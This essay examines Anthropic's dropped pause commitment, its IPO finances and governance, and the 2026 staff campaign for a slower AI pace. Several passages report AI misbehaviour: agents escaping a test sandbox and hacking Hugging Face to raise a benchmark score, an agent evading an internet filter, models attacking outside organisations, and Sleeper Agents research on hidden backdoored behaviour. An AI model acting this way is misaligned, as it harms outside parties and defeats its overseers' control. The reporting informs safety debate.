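In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules about which safety measures it must have before it trains or releases more capable models. It promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped this promise and does not commit Anthropic to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead promises to publish regular Risk Reports and plans for its safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

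Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also argued that one company might be unable to meet some of the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting a model from the best-equipped government hackers. Tests for dangerous abilities had also proved less clear-cut than it had hoped, and governments had been slow to act.

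The main argument is reasonable. If one of four similar labs stops, the other three will probably still build AGI, perhaps somewhat later. But a promise to pause is most valuable when the lab has a lot to lose by pausing, because a lab with a large lead might well pause without a promise. The new condition may also rarely be met. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead in paid models for long. If all three had the same policy and were always within a few months of one another, none of them would ever have to pause.

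Fear of rivals is enough to explain the change, even though Anthropic was preparing the $4.66 billion tender offer for staff shares in the same month. A lab whose staff owned nothing would face the same competitors, and in the race model discussed earlier, labs that fear a disaster race anyway. The shares still matter, because the people who had to judge whether the argument for carrying on was correct would become much richer if they accepted it. Outsiders therefore have good reason to check that argument with extra care.

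### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company said it wanted to slow the development of models that could fully automate AI research, not of the models it was then selling, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

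Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also thinks its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI with less and less human help. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

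Anthropic is therefore asking the whole industry to be careful about something it says its own business depends on. The request could be sincere if the labs face an assurance problem, where each would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same request, because it gains if its rivals slow down and can break its own promise later. One could tell the two cases apart by whether Anthropic supported an agreement with inspections and penalties that it couldn't escape.

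Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't sue them later for hiding them. Anthropic warned, for example, that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company also said its mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. These warnings make it legally easier for Anthropic to put safety before profit, but they aren't promises to do so. Mowshowitz thinks the company even played down how much it would give up for safety, to sound like a normal business.

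### Whether Anthropic could afford a pause

Anthropic's October filing showed roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, by Mowshowitz's count. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives a later figure of $900.9 billion for long-term purchases and leases, mostly of computing, with about half due through 2030. One set of contracts, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

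If Anthropic spread half of the $900.9 billion evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2030, it would pay about $106 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Revenue would have to grow by more than half to cover the compute alone.

But it also held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It then received $91.6 billion from the listing, after the banks used their option to buy extra shares, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). A private share sale brought in another $26 billion. The total is about $249 billion before fees and any spending since June, enough to pay for the compute for more than two years even if every customer left.

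A pause of a few months wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic, and the listing has made one easier to survive. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that having stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", as quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. A pause would mainly threaten Anthropic's position in the market. More than 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. If a new version of Claude were late, many customers could move over time to newer models from OpenAI or Google. The share price would probably fall long before the cash ran out, immediately reducing the staff's wealth.

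### Who could stop a model

The founders had tried to prepare for a conflict between profit and safety. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its stated mission is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) explains that the duty to balance this mission with profit is hard to enforce. The law requires no independent audit of the mission, and courts have decided very few cases. OpenAI's rule is formally stricter. Its directors must ignore shareholders' interests on questions of safety, while Anthropic's directors only have to balance those interests against the mission.

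Shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the stock, or $2 million worth, can sue if the board neglects the mission. Many Anthropic employees now own enough to do this, at least once they turn their options into shares. But an employee who sued to stop a profitable model would be acting against her own financial interest.

The main check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust's development, its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The trustees can't run the company, stop a release or dismiss Amodei themselves, and can only replace directors, who could then do these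 things.

The founders have a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, and four votes are normally enough. If they can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the ordinary shareholders' vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Other employees hold a separate class of shares that carries votes on only a few issues and pays nothing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes all these classes.

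The people with the most power over Anthropic differ widely in what they stand to gain from it:

| Group | Financial stake at the offer price | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | none | elect and remove a majority of directors |
| Seven founders | about $20 billion each | 50.1 per cent of general votes |
| Other staff | most of the $232 billion in share-based pay | vote on a few issues |
| Amazon and Alphabet | about $159 billion and $149 billion | no general vote |
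| Public shareholders | the shares they bought | one vote per share, within the other 49.9 per cent |

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the staff vote with them. This power lasts as long as at least three founders stay. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares are cancelled without payment. The trust keeps its own share and would then be harder to overrule.

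If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release and Amodei disagreed, they would first have to persuade the directors they had appointed to block the release, or replace them with directors who would. The founders could then ask the staff to help them overrule the trust. Staff would have an average of tens of millions of dollars each at stake, and would probably trust Amodei more than five trustees most of them had never met.

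This resembles what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. When clients and investors asked that month whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, the company's top lawyer, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't, TIME reported. He was right that the two structures differ, since Anthropic's staff have a vote, while OpenAI's had to threaten to resign to overrule the board. But that vote makes it easier for founders and staff to defeat a decision they dislike, and they could still threaten to resign.

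There is a case for letting employees do this, because trustees can make mistakes too, and a government or a hostile investor might try to influence them. Employees also know far more about the models than outsiders do. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, so it might not be the group that raises the alarm. In some cases, the staff could want to stop and have to convince the trustees.

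### The founders' pledge

All seven founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares to charity. If they do, each will keep about $4 billion at the offer price, and charities will get about $112 billion in total. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, so charities can't count on the money yet. The founders also sold about 3.4 million shares each in the listing, for roughly $280 million before tax.

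A founder who has $280 million in cash and plans to give away most of the rest has less personal reason to race than someone with a mortgage and unvested options. But she may care a lot about what her charities could do with $16 billion, and a halted model could cost them much of it. The pledge also doesn't reduce the founders' power, since they can sell or give away up to 98 per cent of the shares they held at the listing before they lose their votes, according to Mint. A founder could therefore keep control of Anthropic with almost no money in it, which would remove most of the financial conflict of interest, though shareholders might not like it.

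### The case for working there

Anthropic's defenders argue that other labs will try to build AGI whatever Anthropic does, so it is better for at least one leading lab to be run by people who fear AGI. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic being unaffected by money.

A lab like Anthropic can do safety research that needs the best models. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's attempt to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, to see whether standard training would make it honest. In related experiments, reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to have hidden bad behaviour. Standard safety training often failed to remove it, particularly in the largest models, a pattern they couldn't have found by studying only small ones.

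This advantage may be shrinking. Epoch AI estimates, according to Yeni Şafak, that the best freely downloadable models now trail the leading closed ones by only about four months. With enough compute, outsiders could run many of the same experiments about four months later. They still couldn't study how a lab trains its newest model, or change that model before release.

A leading lab can also set norms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, though Anthropic wasn't the only influence, since the British government was pressing labs for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. A leading lab can loosen norms too. When the lab with the best reputation for safety drops a promise to pause, it becomes harder to ask its competitors to make one.

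Finally, a successful lab can pay for safety work elsewhere. Besides the founders' pledges, Anthropic has put 847 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a public benefit fund. But Anthropic owns the fund, so researchers who depend on it may hesitate to criticise the company.

Joe Carlsmith accepted much of this argument when he joined Anthropic, but he was still very afraid. Carlsmith, a philosopher, is the employee hired to work on Claude's character who planned to accept his shares for now. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future. He thought no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people, and he wanted the world to be much more careful.

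He joined anyway because he thought he could do some good in that job. Somebody was going to decide what values and character Claude should have, and he had spent years thinking about similar questions. He didn't think everyone worried about the danger was obliged to stay away from the labs, though he recognised that working at one could bias him and limit what he said in public.

Carlsmith treats whether Anthropic should exist as a separate question from whether one more careful person there would help, so someone could answer no to the first and yes to the second. But the argument works best for one person at a time. Anthropic could not have reached the frontier without hundreds of people who cared about safety and lent it their skill and reputation. Together, their decisions to join may have added a leading competitor to the race, even if each of them made Anthropic a little safer.

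### The critics

On the day Anthropic listed, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters in San Francisco, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September. They demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Some of the company's former allies have also turned against it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed."

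Adler was reporting the views of unnamed colleagues, so it is hard to know how many people hold them. Their view could also be true even if Anthropic is the most careful lab. Suppose Anthropic has a 40 per cent chance of building AGI first, and each of three rivals has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of disaster is 20 per cent if Anthropic is first and 30 per cent if a rival is. Anthropic is then the company most likely to cause a disaster, at 8 per cent against 6 per cent for each rival. But if Anthropic shut down and its rivals split its chance of being first, the total risk would rise from 26 per cent to 30.

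The critics can answer that the rivals are reckless partly because of Anthropic. If a rival's victory would carry only a 25 per cent risk without Anthropic, shutting Anthropic down would lower the total risk from 26 per cent to 25. In this invented example, Anthropic does harm if its presence raises the risk from a rival's victory by more than four percentage points. It could also do harm by making AGI arrive sooner, even if the risk stayed the same, because governments and researchers would have less time to prepare.

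There is some evidence that the labs push one another. According to Reuters reporting cited in Dagens PS, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Rivals presumably respond to Anthropic in the same way. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, said that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology's abilities might outrun safety.

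If the critics are right, this is mostly an externality, meaning that other people bear most of the harm, though employees who value survival as highly as some claim to would also be harming themselves. Anthropic's account implies that the labs instead have an assurance problem, in which each would slow down if it could trust the others to do the same.

### Evidence that would help

Both sides can explain nearly everything Anthropic has done, so it would be more useful to look for things that only one side expects.

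The clearest evidence against the critics would be Anthropic holding back a finished model for months on safety grounds while a rival released a similar one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, reportedly for safety reasons, so a lab under heavy commercial pressure can do this. If Anthropic did the same now that its shares trade publicly, its staff would see within hours how much money the decision had cost them, and outsiders could see whether the staff supported it. If Anthropic instead released a dangerous model because a competitor was about to release one, that would be equally strong evidence for the critics.

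Internal messages could show how much Anthropic's releases hurry its rivals. Musk's lawsuit made many of OpenAI's messages public. Messages showing that OpenAI or Google managers shortened safety tests because a new Claude was coming would support Anthropic's critics. Its defenders would have a better case if these companies copied Anthropic's safety methods because customers or regulators had come to expect them.

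Anthropic could also settle part of the argument about its staff by publishing how much of their equity each year's hires have bindingly pledged to charity, and what share of staff and compute goes to safety. People who joined in 2022 are far richer than recent hires and can afford to give more, so any comparison of pledges would have to account for wealth. If recent hires gave much less than earlier hires with similar wealth, that would suggest money had changed who joined.

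## The 2026 staff campaign for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about the problem Anthropic describes, that a lab which slows down alone may fall behind. They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself.

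The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thinks this is why so many people could sign. Someone who thought a slowdown premature, or who didn't want to talk about extinction, could still agree that the tools should exist before anyone needs them.

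A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Who signed

A launch-day copy of the public list, saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about the letter a few days later. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed, but Sam Altman did not.

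Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signers on the evening of the launch with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signers work elsewhere in the company, including one in its cloud business. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff.

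It is hard to know what the other 96 per cent thought. Some will have disagreed, and others may not have seen the letter or may have worried about their jobs. But in 2023, within days of Altman's firing, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for his return.

### What signing cost

Most signers took little risk. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so signers at those companies were agreeing with their employers. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta declined to comment, which may have made signing less comfortable there. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signers hid their names, so some people evidently thought there was a risk. But nobody had to give up pay or shares, or promise to stop any work.

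The signers also wanted different things. OpenAI's Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

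Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, complained that the letter was worded vaguely to avoid stating the danger. Mowshowitz agreed that it was vague but thought many signers would have refused to sign a blunter text. Both may be right, but vague wording makes it harder to tell from a signature what the signer would do.

### From group chats to chief executives

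Staff had been discussing the same fears in private. A dozen employees told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Irish Times, about encrypted chats and private dinners at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. When Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic in September, one former colleague wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then posted that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was greater than 10 per cent. Staff at several labs urged their executives to pause.

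That week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She suggested that employees thinking of leaving also consider how to use their leverage if they stayed. It is unclear how many people have joined.

Google DeepMind's UK staff had already voted to unionise in May, mainly over military contracts. *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (Lovely, 2026) lists the results of earlier protests. Google let a Pentagon contract lapse in 2019 after staff objected, but in 2024 it fired 50 employees who protested against a contract with Israel. In 2026, letters signed by hundreds of staff failed to stop new military deals.

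Staff have had more success at OpenAI. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also claimed some credit for OpenAI's support of an AI transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. The company said its policy depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi's sources said executives also had their own reasons to change course, since they expected some regulation and wanted to influence it.

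On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi interpreted the firings as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent, though the public evidence doesn't show whether dissent contributed to them.

### Four labs agree in a day

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

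Altman had told staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until widely recognised safety standards existed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further the previous Sunday. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

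Like the staff letter, the executives' statements were weak because a chief executive loses nothing by saying that everyone should slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the statements. The safety campaigner Max Tegmark, quoted by Hindustan Times, welcomed the agreement but wanted the labs to make their promises legally binding.

### Washington's answer

The Trump administration was mostly unsympathetic. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is an argument against the United States pausing alone. The July signers shared his worry, so they had asked for an international effort.

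The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that wouldn't happen. At the end of September, he and the heads of several AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which doesn't limit the pace of AI development. Members of Congress, including Senators Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for investigations and regulation.

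The government can block the release of a model. Earlier in 2026 it cited national security to stop Anthropic and OpenAI from releasing new models, and both companies complied until it reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the letter would influence the government. He argued that staff letters work when they pressure managers, as in 2023, but that physicists who signed letters against nuclear weapons had little influence on policy. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that officials find such letters very useful because they know they don't understand AI well and need credible experts to point to.

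### Why the labs paused

OpenAI's first pause came before the letter. Altman said in a podcast released on 28 July that the company had paused its testing after the Hugging Face attack while it improved the isolation of its test systems. In August it began a two-week pause in some training of models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026).

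A second security failure led to a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

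Anthropic disclosed in late July that its own models had attacked outside organisations during tests. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

So security incidents explain the pauses better than staff pressure does. They also help explain the staff pressure, since many employees became more worried after the Hugging Face attack. Staff may still have lengthened the pauses, or made it easier for managers to admit that something had gone wrong.

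These pauses are also some evidence against the claim that no lab can slow down alone. OpenAI stopped important work for weeks while its rivals carried on, and it still released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a "generational leap", in early September. However, a lab that can pause for a few weeks might not be able to pause for a year.

### Whether staff would slow down together

The campaign would fit an assurance problem if many employees would stop dangerous work once they knew that enough others would too. Most signers stayed in their jobs, as such employees would without that assurance, but employees who would never stop might also sign a letter and stay.

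In this invented example, three researchers each consider stopping work on more capable AI for six months. Each would lose $300,000 in pay and unvested shares by stopping while most others continue. They feel differently about a slowdown that enough people join.

| Researcher | Too few stop, she stops | Too few stop, she carries on | Enough stop, so does she | Enough stop, she carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
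| Wants to slow down with the others | −$300,000 | 0 | +$400,000 | +$250,000 |
| Wants the others to slow down | −$300,000 | 0 | +$400,000 | +$600,000 |
| Wants speed | −$300,000 | 0 | −$500,000 | −$200,000 |

The researcher in the top row has an assurance problem. She should stop if she thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that enough others will. The researcher in the middle row is in a prisoner's dilemma. She would much prefer a joint slowdown to none, but she does better by carrying on whatever the others do. The researcher in the bottom row hopes the campaign fails.

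All three kinds of employee could have signed the July letter. Even the last kind might want a plan for emergencies, as Sawyer did. The signatures therefore can't show how many employees are of each kind.

The signers' comments don't settle the question either. Leo Gao of OpenAI described an assurance problem, in which nobody will stop alone but everyone must coordinate to survive. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* quotes his colleague Shantanu Jain, who wrote that it is in the interest of individual companies and countries "to push the accelerator all the way down", even if humanity would be better off moving more slowly. If he is right, a company would gain by speeding up even if it knew its rivals would slow down.

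A survey asking lab staff what pace they want could help, but nobody appears to have published one. It would need to ask staff what they would do if most of their colleagues stopped, because researchers in both the top and middle rows would say they want everyone to slow down. The answers should also be anonymous, since employees may want to please their colleagues or managers.

### People who want AI sooner

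Some people think there is no collective problem to solve. Critics of the safety campaigners argue that the dangers are exaggerated and that gains in productivity and drug discovery outweigh them. Some also regard the labs' earlier warnings about job losses as marketing. Even some signers strongly hope for faster progress. One OpenAI employee who signed assured her more impatient followers that she was still "on the side of eliminating death and disease" and would fight a permanent pause.

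Delaying advanced AI could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, a six-month delay would lead to three million more deaths. But if the delay made human extinction less likely by even 0.04 percentage points, it would save slightly more than three million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

The disagreement is mostly about whether a delay would make AI safer. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that six months wouldn't reduce it, should want the labs to hurry. She would also think better of the personal race, because people who join a lab to get rich would be speeding up cures for everyone else. But if she is wrong about the risk, people who never agreed to take it will suffer most of the harm.

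### How a conditional pledge would work

A conditional pledge commits employees to stop work only if enough others sign it too. Suppose four labs each have 2,000 people working on more capable AI. Staff pledge to stop this work for six months once 60 per cent at every lab have signed, or 1,200 people per lab and 4,800 in total.

If 1,500 sign at the first lab, 1,300 at the second, 1,250 at the third and 900 at the fourth, nobody has to stop. The total is 4,950, but only 45 per cent of staff at the fourth lab have signed. This rule means staff at the first three labs don't have to stop while a rival carries on almost as before. It also lets 801 people at one lab block a plan that the other 7,199 support.

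The researcher who wants to slow down with the others can sign the pledge without risking stopping alone, even if she thinks success is unlikely. She loses nothing if too few people sign, and if enough do, she prefers stopping to carrying on. The researcher who only wants the others to slow down can sign too, but once the pledge takes effect, she gains $200,000 by secretly breaking it.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that staff pledge to stop capability work for several months if enough people at each frontier lab do the same. They could take leave, refuse the work or switch to safety projects. A secure website would show how many people at each lab had signed, without naming the labs, and would keep signers' names secret until the pledge took effect. The first step would be to survey staff about which terms they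 might accept. The author wasn't able to run the project personally.

The campaign was partly inspired by synthetic biologists' decision to stop working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because such organisms might be catastrophically dangerous. AI researchers who made a similar choice would give up much more money, and their employers would be more likely to object.

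The proposed pledge would need far more support than the July letter had. If 60 per cent of all staff had to sign, Anthropic would need about six times as many signers as the letter had on its first evening, OpenAI 18 times as many and Google DeepMind 31 times as many. A pledge limited to researchers would need fewer signers, but they would be promising to stop work.

### What the pledge leaves open

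Even a successful pledge might slow AI less than its supporters hope. If researchers have an exponent of 0.4 in the earlier formula for AI progress, and compute stays fixed, losing 60 per cent of them would cut progress to 69 per cent of its old speed, so a six-month stoppage would delay AI by about 1.8 months. If researchers and compute can't replace each other at all, the delay could be 3.6 months.

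The labs could also hire replacements. If they quickly filled half of the vacancies with equally good people, the delay would shrink from 1.8 months to about 24 days. Or they could use AI to do more of the work. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. Lovely argues that researchers will lose their leverage once AI can fully automate their jobs, so a pledge that takes years to organise may come too late. But labs would struggle to replace their best people, and if many of them stopped, the delay could be longer than the formula's estimate.

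It would also be hard to check who had really stopped. An employee could say she had moved to safety research while still helping to train the next model. DeepMind's union members have considered "research strikes", in which they would avoid work that greatly improves Google's products but keep making small updates so that managers wouldn't notice. If their own managers couldn't tell that they had stopped, researchers at OpenAI couldn't either.

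The website would have a similar problem before the pledge took effect. It would need to verify, without revealing names to employers, that each person worked at a lab, and the proposal had no full solution. A foreign employee fired for taking part might have only 60 days to find a new visa sponsor, and researchers in China could face more serious trouble with their government.

Finally, labs outside the agreement would keep working. A commenter on the post estimated in May that the labs he considered least trustworthy were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long stop would need some of their staff to join too. The proposal already includes Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. But each added lab makes the threshold harder to reach, and investors could fund a new lab after the others had signed.

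### Agreements between companies and countries

Even if staff agree to slow down, their companies still compete with each other. A company can raise pay to break a pledge or hire people who refuse to join it. Even a company that wants to pause could lose its most ambitious researchers to rivals, so the pause might speed those rivals up.

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommends keeping these researchers happy with early warning, other projects or several years of paid leave. A year's leave for 1,000 people at $1.5 million each would cost $1.5 billion. That is affordable for a company like Anthropic, whose compute commitments total roughly $106 billion a year.

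Antitrust law could stop the companies from slowing down together. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to delay better models might count as such an agreement. People who knew about discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told the New York Times that both companies were worried about this. Altman said any slowdown must not look like "collusion among the frontier labs". A government rule would largely avoid the problem, which is one reason the July signers asked Washington for help rather than their own managers. John Schulman, who signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing a mechanism without waiting for the government.

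OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to list their shares. Anthropic filed confidentially in June and three days later called for a way to slow or pause AI. OpenAI announced its filing on the same day that Altman and Pachocki supported a global body that could help slow development. Some sceptics thought money problems, rather than safety, gave the companies a reason to delay going public. But a company about to sell shares has good reason to promise investors fast growth, so the listings made a long pause harder to accept.

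An agreement among American companies could still fail if Chinese labs did not slow down too. US companies and officials fear this partly because Chinese models that anyone can download are catching up. A slowdown that included China would need inspections that both governments trusted, since each could otherwise suspect the other of cheating. The July signers asked for tools for such inspections, but building them could take years, and many signers fear that the danger will come sooner.

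### How investors responded

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded when Amodei published his essay, so no share price showed what their investors thought of it. Broad share indices are a poor substitute because interest rates and company profits also move them, but they do show how many people have a stake in the outcome. Axios reported in July that about 40 per cent of the US stock market was tied to AI, and that those shares made up a record third of American wealth.

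The best evidence is Anthropic's listing two months later. Investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion although its chief executive had just called for slower progress, and the shares rose on the first day. Investors may not have believed that he would slow down, or they may have thought that a slowdown wouldn't hurt Anthropic much if its rivals had to join it, since all of them could spend less on the race. The later fall in the share price doesn't help to show which explanation is right, because there was no new pause that could have caused it.

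Some investors may want safety for commercial reasons. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies must put safety first and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. If enough researchers would leave over these issues, a lab that ignores them could lose more money than one that slows down a little.

By the end of November, the coalition behind the letter was less united. Guidelight AI Standards, which Steven Adler co-founded, had helped organise the letter that Amodei signed. After Anthropic's listing, Adler told Nolan that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Coxon had joined the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, while most of those who had signed the letter with him still worked at the labs.
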